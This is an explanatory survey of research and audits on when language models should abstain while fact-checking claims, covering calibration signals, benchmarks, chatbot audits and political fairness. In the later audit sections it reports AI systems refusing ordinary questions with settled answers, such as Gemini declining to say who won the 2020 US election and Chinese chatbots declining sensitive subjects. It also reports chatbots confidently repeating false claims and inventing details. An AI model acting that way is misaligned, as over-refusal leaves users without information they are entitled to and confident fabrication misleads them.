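A model can estimate how sure it should be in several ways. All of them can fail when dozens of articles repeat one early report:

| Signal | What it measures | When every source repeats one report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is when asked | Can rise with each copy |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write "true" instead of "false" | Can be high because everything the model has read points one way |
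| Agreement between samples | How often the model gives the same verdict when asked again | The answers agree because they all rely on the same report |
| Sufficiency of evidence | Whether the passages address every essential part of the claim | The report can cover every part and still be wrong |

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are correct, even when no copied reports are involved. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models about claims without giving them evidence. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict every time on 96% of the claims, but about a third of those verdicts were wrong. Repeating a question can expose random variation in a model's answers but not a mistake that it makes every time.

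Sufficiency is the only one of the four based directly on the evidence, but models often mistake related material for proof. In the validation study, 39 of the Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" had no passages on their subject, and the checker got only one wrong. Another 26 had passages about a related claim, and it got 15 wrong. When Pavlíček and colleagues let it search all of Wikipedia, it got 14 of these 65 claims right, down from 49. They did not check whether the evidence justified any of the extra verdicts.

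In their study of model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the real evidence for 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave verdicts on 43 and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the dataset's labels, so the models may have remembered the answers or found something relevant in the passages. Others were groundless. In a more elaborate procedure, several copies of the 9B model proposed and checked quotations. They judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be false, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

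### Many copies of one report

Copied reports are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the supplied reports. The small open model Phi-4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given the same text from three outlets.

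Letting the model abstain didn't prevent this. Phi-4 answered "unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, answered "unsure" for 89% after one report and 41% after three copies. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted every claim.

One remedy is to tell the model where the reports came from. When told that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but Phi-4 still accepted 82%. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that asking models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not remove it.

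Removing the copies before the model reads them is more reliable. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and showed the model one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of false claims that Phi-4 accepted from roughly 60% to 9%, or to 14% when another model had reworded the copies. Their software is much worse at spotting ordinary journalism that draws on a shared source, recognising only 17% of such articles. It also can't detect outlets that coordinate a false story without copying each other.

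*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a useful test for such cases, which is to trace each source's support for the claim to its origin. Two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses count as two sources, even if they covered the same event.

A second report from the same source may add a little evidence if it is neither an exact copy of the first nor fully independent of it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports add when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1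 Sol did so almost perfectly. But when the errors were unrelated, the instruction moved their answers further from the correct probability.

AI agents that share an underlying model or a search collection are a similar case, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

### Abstention caused by the question

A model may also abstain because of how someone asks the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" to the permitted answers on questions that all had a definite answer. On true-or-false logic problems, three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. On four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time.

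The two groups contained different questions, so the gap does not show that the true-or-false format itself causes abstention. When the researchers relabelled the true-or-false answers as A, B and C, the models abstained about as often. The researchers attribute the abstention to the extra option. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

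Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if the threshold for answering is 75%, so some of these abstentions may have been reasonable. The explanations were less defensible, because the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

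Political fact-checking usually offers the options "true", "false" and "not enough information", which is the format that caused the most abstention. A developer can check for this problem by asking a model about claims that the evidence clearly settles, with and without the third option. If the model gets them right only without that option, the option is probably causing the abstentions. Larger Gemma models were less prone to this.

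### Prior belief and new evidence

A model usually has some belief about a claim before it reads any evidence. To test what happens when the evidence conflicts with that belief, Sun and colleagues took claims from fact-checking sites and altered the evidence so that it pointed to the wrong answer. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly from memory, but only 45% after reading the altered evidence. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64% to the same level, so Qwen's better memory gave it no advantage once the evidence was misleading.

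They also tried asking a model the same question repeatedly, both from memory and with the evidence, and choosing whichever answer was more stable. With equal amounts of correct and misleading evidence, this method was 57% to 63% accurate across six models. That was better than most of the alternatives they tried, but not far above guessing.

Prior belief deserves much less weight when a claim concerns something that happened after the model's training data ends. The model's memory is then like a list of cases that stops before the date in question, so the absence of an event from it is no reason to think the event didn't happen. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had wrongly rejected from memory, and gave the models accurate evidence for them. The share they still got wrong varied enormously:

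| Model | Still wrong after accurate evidence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 75% |

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The ranking is also misleading because every claim in the test was true, so a model that accepted whatever it read would have had a perfect score. Llama 3 8B came close to a perfect score, but it was also the most easily misled by altered evidence, staying right on only 30% of the claims it had consistently got right from memory. A fairer test would include false claims about recent events, with evidence that contradicts them, so that a model could do well only by reading the evidence correctly.

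## What models say while evidence is still arriving

The benchmark in *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that fairer test. It mixes true and false claims about recent news and restricts by date what a model can read, so it can show whether the model's answers change as evidence arrives.

### The same claims on three dates

The researchers took 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and collected an average of 34 web pages about each. For copyright reasons, they kept only the pages' titles, sources and publication times. OpenAI's o4-mini used this material to write 4,392 claims, about a third real, a third fake and a third ambiguous, and the researchers reviewed them. Every model then judged each claim three times, first with evidence published at least three days before the headline's date, then with evidence up to that date, and finally with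 evidence up to three days after it.

LiveFact has two answer keys. One contains final labels, which never change. The other contains as-of labels, which depend on whether a human expert could have judged the claim from the evidence available by each date. "Ambiguous" is the benchmark's term for "not enough information":

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline date | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
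| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |
| Final label | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |

Nearly all the change happens between the first date and the second, when 2,100 claims stop being ambiguous. Only 109 more do so over the next three days. The 1,473 claims in the last row never resolve because o4-mini wrote them to be unverifiable. Its instructions suggested, for example, stating a public figure's private motive as fact or adding a plausible action that nobody had recorded. LiveFact therefore has many claims that nobody has reported on yet and many that the news has already settled, but very few from the period in between, when early reports are incomplete or contradict each other.

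Judging a claim at the first date is closer to forecasting than to weighing disputed evidence. For example, one claim is that a student escaped from gunmen who had abducted girls from a school in north-western Nigeria. If the evidence stops before the kidnapping, the model only has to identify that there is nothing to weigh, which is relatively easy for models. Similarly, the checker that Pavlíček and colleagues built did far worse when given passages about a related claim than when given none.

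### Early caution and late accuracy

At the earliest date, 84.2% of the claims are ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right more often than any of the 18 models in the main comparison. To account for this, Xu and colleagues also report macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines how often a model is right when it uses that label with how often it uses the label when it should. Macro F1 averages the scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The program would score 91 out of 100 on "ambiguous" and zero on the other two, for an average of 30.

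The table compares that program with some of the models, using the as-of labels:

| | Accuracy, three days before | Macro F1, three days before | Accuracy, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 30 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 61 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64 | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 60 | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 54 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 54 | 82.0% |
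| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 34 | 69.4% |

Different models do best before and after the event. GPT-5.2 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.1 at the earliest date but 3.5 points less accurate at the last. Whether GPT-5.2 is the better fact-checker depends on how much worse a premature verdict is than a needless abstention.

To identify models that recognise missing evidence, the researchers use a "reasoning gap", which is a model's accuracy at the earliest date against the as-of labels minus its accuracy against the final labels. They call Llama-3.1-8B "uncertainty aware" because its gap is 38 points. But under the paper's formulas, both accuracies come from the same answers, graded against different labels. A program that always answers "ambiguous" would match 84.2% of the as-of labels and 33.5% of the final ones, so its gap would be 51 points, larger than any model's.

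A habit of abstaining can therefore produce a big gap. Llama-3.1-8B probably has that habit to some extent, since it is right on only half the claims once the evidence is in. But its macro F1 of 60 shows that it found some of the few claims that the early evidence already settled, so it wasn't abstaining indiscriminately.

The overall ranking has a related flaw because two of the twelve scores it averages compare a model's earliest answers with final labels that the evidence could not yet support. A model that gave the correct as-of answer every time would match only 49% of those labels. gpt-oss-120b matched the most, at 56%, which required some lucky or well-informed guesses. Xu and colleagues warn that this score rewards guessing but include it in the average. Without those two scores, GPT-5.2 rises from fourth place to a virtual tie with the leader, Qwen3-235B.

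To check whether models relied on memorised facts, the researchers replaced the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones. At the earliest date, this raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy against the as-of labels from 65% to 82%. The model must have abstained on many claims that it had judged when the names were familiar, so recognising a politician may have been enough to make it give a verdict. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

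The team repeated the test with 4,222 claims from December 2025 and got much the same results. The best of the eight models they ran scored 82.8% at the earliest date, again just below the 83.7% that a program would have scored by always answering "ambiguous". The repeat shows that the patterns are stable, but it can't show whether the labels are right because it used the same method for writing claims.

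### When a label treats caution as an error

The labels matter most for the paper's conclusion that advanced models are now more likely to be too cautious than to accept a false claim. On the headline date, evidence supposedly contradicted 1,390 claims. GPT-5.2 rated 83% of them fake, three real and 147 ambiguous, and returned nothing for 83 claims.

As an example of excessive caution, Xu and colleagues cite GPT-5.2's response to a claim that a senior US diplomat privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. The model answered "ambiguous" because the coverage was about the Gaza truce in general and did not corroborate the demand. The researchers object that the evidence, including official minutes, contradicts the claim. But the models saw only titles, sources and dates, and it is hard to see how a headline could show that a diplomat did not make a private demand.

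Fake and ambiguous claims are generally hard to tell apart because o4-mini wrote the fake ones by inventing details that the coverage did not support and the ambiguous ones by adding details that the coverage did not record. One fake claim was that, according to a leaked bulletin, three stranded Chinese astronauts had used more than 65% of their emergency oxygen. An ambiguous claim about the same event was that Beijing delayed a docking by 45 minutes so that it would coincide with the evening news on state television. A reader with only the headlines could reasonably abstain on both, so some of the 147 GPT-5.2 responses counted as errors may be correct abstentions.

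The researchers describe the 83 empty replies as safety refusals, but empty replies could have other causes. They limited most models to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, and other models that reason at length before answering ran out of space. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, its average score rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.2 could also have run out of tokens in some of the cases where its reply was empty.

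### An abstention option with no right answer

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had already settled between 2007 and October 2024. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or abstain by answering "not enough information".

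These models, which include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Relying on memory, the standard models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory and 0.76 in a version that could search the web. Ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given summaries of six PolitiFact articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, and the right article was among the six for 98% of claims, so the score mostly shows that the model could find the matching article and copy its verdict.

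Every claim had a PolitiFact rating, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer. The researchers left that label out when they averaged scores across labels, but abstaining still lowered a model's score because each abstention counted as a failure to identify the claim's rating.

The paper's appendix covers abstention in the runs where models had the summaries. The models typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, and nearly twice as often on claims that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire. As a proxy for the correct answer, DeVerna and colleagues assumed that a model should abstain if the matching article was missing from its summaries and give a rating if it was there. By this standard, the models did poorly, often abstaining when they had the article and giving a rating when they didn't.

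Scoring well on this standard is hard because the matching article was missing for only about 3% of claims. If a model abstained on 10% of claims, at most about three in ten of its abstentions could be right, even if it abstained every time the article was missing. When the article was missing, the standard also counts a correct verdict as a mistake, even if the model's training data already showed that the claim was false or a related article contained the answer. The extra abstentions on Pants on Fire claims may have been sensible, because the search missed the matching article more often for those claims.

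DeVerna and colleagues say they did not test breaking news. Their figures show how often models abstain when the answer is usually available to them, so a high rate would be a fault. At LiveFact's earliest date, abstaining is nearly always right. A developer needs both kinds of test, because a model could do well on abstention in the first by always answering and in the second by never answering.

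### Larger and smaller models

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) examined how confidence changes with a model's size by giving nine models 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had assessed. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones but more confident. The gaps in performance were largest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. Organisations with little money tend to use small models, so they may be getting the least reliable verdicts with the fewest signs of doubt.

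LiveFact suggests that a model's size does not reliably predict how cautious it is. Llama-3.3-70B is almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B but was far more likely to give a verdict before the event. Among the Qwen models, accuracy at the earliest date rose from 38% for the 4B model to 83% for the 32B model, then fell to 67% for the largest, the 235B model. These models also differ in training, which probably matters at least as much as size.

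### Chatbots before and after a fact check

Benchmarks like these control what a model can read, but the chatbots people use can search the web. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). The study it describes tested six commercial chatbots on emerging news. Their accuracy varied considerably by region and fell when the questions were flawed.

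Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studies how models' answers change as evidence arrives. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. In August 2026, the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not report how many answers it had collected, so the error rate can't be calculated.

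Many of the errors were verdicts on images and videos. Grok and ChatGPT both said that a clip of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a broadcaster's name, a date and a street. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Doubting everything on social media would have prevented the first mistake but not the second.

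Publishing a fact check often helped. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real corrected themselves afterwards, and so did Grok on a fake picture of burning ambulances. But Full Fact lists six errors made after publication, five of which repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

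These corrections show that a model can use a fact check once someone has written one, but not whether its first answer was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. To assess abstention, Full Fact would need to record what a careful person could have established on the day the model was first asked. Some of the images might have been identifiable by then, while for others the best reply would have been that the source was unknown.

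OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model could not open a link, it had no basis for a verdict. That makes the test less informative about how well models recognise fake images, but it makes the confident answers worse, because a model that can't see a picture should say that it can't. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them, but Full Fact's articles were already online by then.

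The charity Full Fact published its next report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They assessed the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations, and whether it recognised that its information might be out of date.

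Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The correct answers were on the public record, so the models needed to look up the current rule or say which part of the UK they meant, not abstain.

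Asking a chatbot the same question every day shows whether its answers keep up with the evidence, which a single test can't. If an answer changes overnight and the evidence hasn't, at least one of the two answers was poorly grounded. The chatbot has missed a policy change if its answer stays the same afterward.

### How auditors score a reply that withholds judgement

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has tested leading chatbots regularly since 2024. In its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts sort replies into three groups: debunks, which refute the false claim; misinformation, which repeats it; and non-responses, which do neither. Non-responses include both "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question," so NewsGuard combines abstention with refusal and treats both as failures.

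Over one year, the mix of replies changed a lot. The share that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to none, a figure quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The remaining rows follow from these:

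| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Coverage | 69% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |

"Nearly doubles" is accurate, but much of the increase came from chatbots answering more of the prompts. Among replies that took a position, the share that was wrong rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard cites chatbots' growing tendency to answer everything as a key reason for the increase, which came as they gained access to the live web.

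Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much harm a false answer does. NewsGuard's total failure rate, which counts both false answers and non-responses, improved from 49% to 35%. If a debunk earns 1 point, a non-response 0 and a false answer −1, the average score per 100 replies fell from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses 3 points instead, the score fell from −3 to −40. The scores are equal when a false answer loses about 0.8 points, so anyone who thinks repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as a debunk does good should prefer the 2024 chatbots.

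It is hard to identify a trend from two months, though, because the claims come from current news and are harder in some months than in others. In July 2025, a month before the 35% figure, chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time and gave no response 5% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The total failure rate had been 40% in June.

NewsGuard now publishes its tests quarterly. The January 2026 edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false answers at more than 28%. For the newest edition, published in June, it tested 11 chatbots in May on another ten false claims. Later audits of narrower subjects found similar rates. In July, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33%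 in Mandarin.

Scoring every non-response as a failure is reasonable if proof that the claim was false was easy to find when the analysts asked, but harsher if that proof had only just appeared. In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace, but NewsGuard found that *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had spread the story widely enough to flood search results. A chatbot that found several reputable reports and one company's denial had grounds for doubt, even if a more careful search would have supported a debunk, yet NewsGuard scores it the same as one that refuses to discuss Iran.

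Refusals deserve the harsher treatment because they don't depend on the evidence. In 2024 Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections. Gemini wouldn't even say who had won the 2020 US presidential election and referred people to Google Search. The result was long settled, so abstention would have been wrong too. That episode is over, but other chatbots still refuse political questions. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China false claims, against 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

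### Caveats in the sixth paragraph

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of six popular chatbots. Working with NewsGuard, NPR took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers asked two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of results from traditional search engines did. NPR collected the answers in mid-July 2026, and several of the companies have released newer models since.

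NPR's scoring has no category for abstention either. To count as a debunk, a reply had to open with an accurate answer or a challenge to the question's premise, analyse the story or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called replies that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures, along with those that met none. A chatbot that opened by saying it could not yet confirm the story would therefore fail, whatever it went on to say. This was usually fair because NewsGuard had already written fact checks of all 15 stories, but the same scoring would be wrong for a story that broke an hour ago.

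A caveat is less useful when it appears late in an answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. This caveat was correct and identified the missing evidence, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but may not excuse the paragraphs of disinformation above them.

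ChatGPT gave a better reply when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It said the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. ChatGPT thus explained why it would not vouch for a figure, and its reply would be useful even to someone who read no further.

The summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than the chatbots. Microsoft Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them failed to debunk the story. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. This removes the false answers, but users can't tell whether the evidence is weak, the subject is off limits or Bing has no summary. Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links.

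Wack has also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as is usual just after a rumour starts. Some of the stories NPR asked about were already months old, so the tools may have answered more accurately than they would have on the first day.

### What people ask Grok

The stories that NPR and NewsGuard use are all false, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. These tests can't show whether a chatbot also rejects true claims, which matters because people seem to ask chatbots about those too.

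In an October 2026 study, Wack and Warren examined what happens when users of X ask Grok to verify a post. When Grok gave a true-or-false verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Professional fact-checkers judged only 8.0% of the claims they checked to be true.

The professional fact-checkers were judging a more doubtful set of claims than Grok was. Even a perfect fact-checker would call more posts true if more of them were true, so Grok's higher rate of "true" verdicts does not by itself show that it gives that verdict far too often.

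If only 8% of the posts were true, as among the professionals' claims, and Grok recognised all of them, it would also have to call 47% of the false posts true to reach 51.4%. That error rate would be very high compared with the other tests. If Grok instead called 25% of the false posts true, roughly the rate at which the chatbots in NPR's test failed, about 35% of the posts would have to be true. So Grok may well be too lenient, but users are probably also asking about many more true claims than fact-checkers publish on.

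The gap doesn't show which of Grok's verdicts were right. To find out, researchers would need people to check a random sample of the same posts, using only the information available when Grok replied. The sample should include posts on which Grok gave no verdict, so that researchers can also tell whether it abstained on the right ones.

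## Whether abstention treats political sides alike

A model can be equally accurate about two political parties and still favour one of them through its choice of when to abstain. In this invented example, each party makes 100 claims, half of them true:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims: called true / called false / abstained | 42 / 3 / 5 | 12 / 3 / 35 |
| False claims: called false / called true / abstained | 12 / 3 / 35 | 42 / 3 / 5 |
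| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 10% |

The model rules on 60 claims by each party and gets 54 of each right, so coverage and selective risk match. But a reader would see it rate 45 of Party A's claims true and 15 false, and 15 of Party B's true and 45 false. This could happen if the model needed stronger evidence to rate A's claims false than B's, and weaker evidence to rate them true. To find the problem, an auditor has to check true and false claims separately, which shows that the model abstains on 70% of A's false claims but only 10% of B's.

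*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing error rates at matched coverage, because a model that withholds verdicts at random makes fewer errors about a party's claims without judging them any better.

### Three tests that can conflict

An auditor could ask a model to pass any of these tests:

- Equal abstention on mirrored claims: the model abstains equally often on claims that differ only in the party they concern, when the evidence is equally strong.
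- Equal selective risk: the same share of its verdicts is wrong for each party.
- Equal calibration: the model is calibrated on each party's claims taken separately.

Real claims about politicians from different parties rarely match exactly, because no two governors have the same record. A tester can instead invent two governors, attach the same audit report to each, and change only the party.

The tests can conflict when one party's claims are true more often. Suppose 60% of Party A's claims are true and 30% of Party B's. A supporting document exists for 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones, regardless of party:

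| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a document | 28, of which 24 are true (86%) | 19, of which 12 are true (63%) |
| Claims without one | 72, of which 36 are true (50%) | 81, of which 18 are true (22%) |

The model needs 75% confidence to give a verdict. If it ignores party, it gives all 47 documented claims a 77% chance of being true and calls them true. It abstains on the rest because only 65% of them are false. This passes the mirrored test, but 14% of its verdicts on A and 37% of its verdicts on B are wrong. Its 77% estimate is also too low for A and too high for B.

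If the model takes party into account, it is calibrated for both. It still calls A's documented claims true but now abstains on B's. It also calls all 81 of B's undocumented claims false, because 78% of them are, while abstaining on A's. Party B could fairly object that the model called its claims false without finding anything about them.

Capping selective risk at 15% for each party would leave A with 28 verdicts and B with none. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which applies the same error limit to every group, warns that a group with a structurally high error rate will always get fewer answers.

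The mirrored test seems the best of the three for verdicts, because a speaker's party is a poor substitute for evidence about the claim. The choice of test matters less when the evidence is better. If a document were 100 times as likely to exist for a true claim as for a false one, the probabilities would be 99% for A and 98% for B, and the model would label both claims true. The tests conflict most when evidence is thin, which is also when the decision whether to abstain matters most.

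### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Nobody knows what share of each party's claims is true. Developers would probably estimate it from published fact checks, which cover only the claims that fact-checkers chose to check.

In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), Chuai, Zhao and colleagues examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians, and 9,308 statements contained at least one. Compared with statements rated true, those rated false were 88.1% more likely to mention a Democrat and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. They counted Half True as false, but the pattern held when they excluded mixed ratings.

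The study recorded whom a statement was about, not who made it, so its result looks like a bias against Democrats only if mentioning a politician means the same as checking that politician's honesty. One of the false statements accused John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, of rigging polls, so rating it false defends a Democrat. False statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to be pro-Republican, so critics who think fact-checkers lean left could cite the same data.

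There are explanations other than bias. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which people on the right were more likely to believe and share misinformation, so more false attacks on Democrats may be in circulation. Fact-checkers with limited time also prioritize claims that could spread or do harm, and Wack and Warren add that fact-checkers need claims they can check with available evidence. None of this rules out political preference. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know which claims fact-checkers saw but did not check.

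Fact-checkers' choice of which claims to check can mislead a model even if every rating is correct. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false. Fact-checkers cover 60 of one party's false claims, 30 of the other's, and 30 true claims by each. Among the checked claims, 67% of the first party's and 50% of the second's would be false, although the rate across all claims is 30% for both.

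A model that searches the web will also find more evidence about the subjects that fact-checkers cover most, so it might rule on one party's claims and abstain on the other's without having any political leaning. DeVerna and colleagues argue that search tools for models should prioritize high-quality fact-checking material. This should make verdicts more accurate, but it would also make the model's coverage depend more on what fact-checkers choose to check.

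### How abstaining can widen a gap

A model trained on ratings from PolitiFact and Snopes could learn that statements naming a Democrat are usually false. It would then confidently rate some true statements false, and a confidence threshold removes only low-confidence verdicts. If a model gets six claims right at 70% confidence and four wrong at 95%, a 75% threshold leaves only the four wrong verdicts.

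In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found milder versions of this in five image and text datasets, each with a known shortcut. For example, many patients with fluid around the lungs have a chest tube, so a model reading X-rays can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients.

As the models abstained more, their average accuracy rose on all five collections, but the results were worse for the group on which each model was initially least accurate. That group's accuracy fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs and the models could use gender as a shortcut. On three other collections, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to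 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also calculated that the groups with the worst results would have done better if each model had kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group, so the models' confidence was adding to the disparity. Training that made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention largely solved the problem, and abstaining then improved every group's results. That training requires group labels, so for political claims developers would have to record which party each training claim concerned.

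These models were small and did not handle political claims, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that abstaining can also make predictions worse for a minority when a model predicts numbers instead of categories. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such gaps to models being less certain about under-represented groups. In politics, these groups might include small parties and local candidates whom few journalists cover.

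A model can abstain more often on one side's claims without being unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted pupils' answers abstained on 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder mathematics questions. If one party makes more forecasts and the other more claims about past spending, a fair model should abstain more often on the first party's claims. An auditor should therefore compare enough claims of similar type and difficulty to tell a real gap from chance.

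Very frequent abstention can also hide unfairness. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that didn't include enough information to answer. The models correctly abstained on most of them, which left too few answers for the usual fairness measures to show much about differences between groups.

A model can also treat political sides unevenly before it reaches a verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to write passages for and against claims, as part of an automated fact-checking system. It refused to write in support of some claims about Donald Trump or COVID-19, but readily wrote critical passages on controversial topics where it would not write supportive ones. The system's final verdicts changed little, so an audit of verdicts alone would probably have missed the difference.

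### False balance and early verdicts

Critics of abstention worry about false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. If a model abstains whenever a claim is disputed, anyone can prevent a verdict by disputing it. This rewards whichever party denies more established facts, such as a certified election result. A model that abstained equally often on both parties' claims could therefore be treating them unfairly.

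The opposing worry is that an early verdict makes a mistake seem authoritative. PolitiFact's editors withdrew their rating of the man-made virus claim after eight months. A chatbot's mistake may be harder to correct, because people who received the answer may never ask again.

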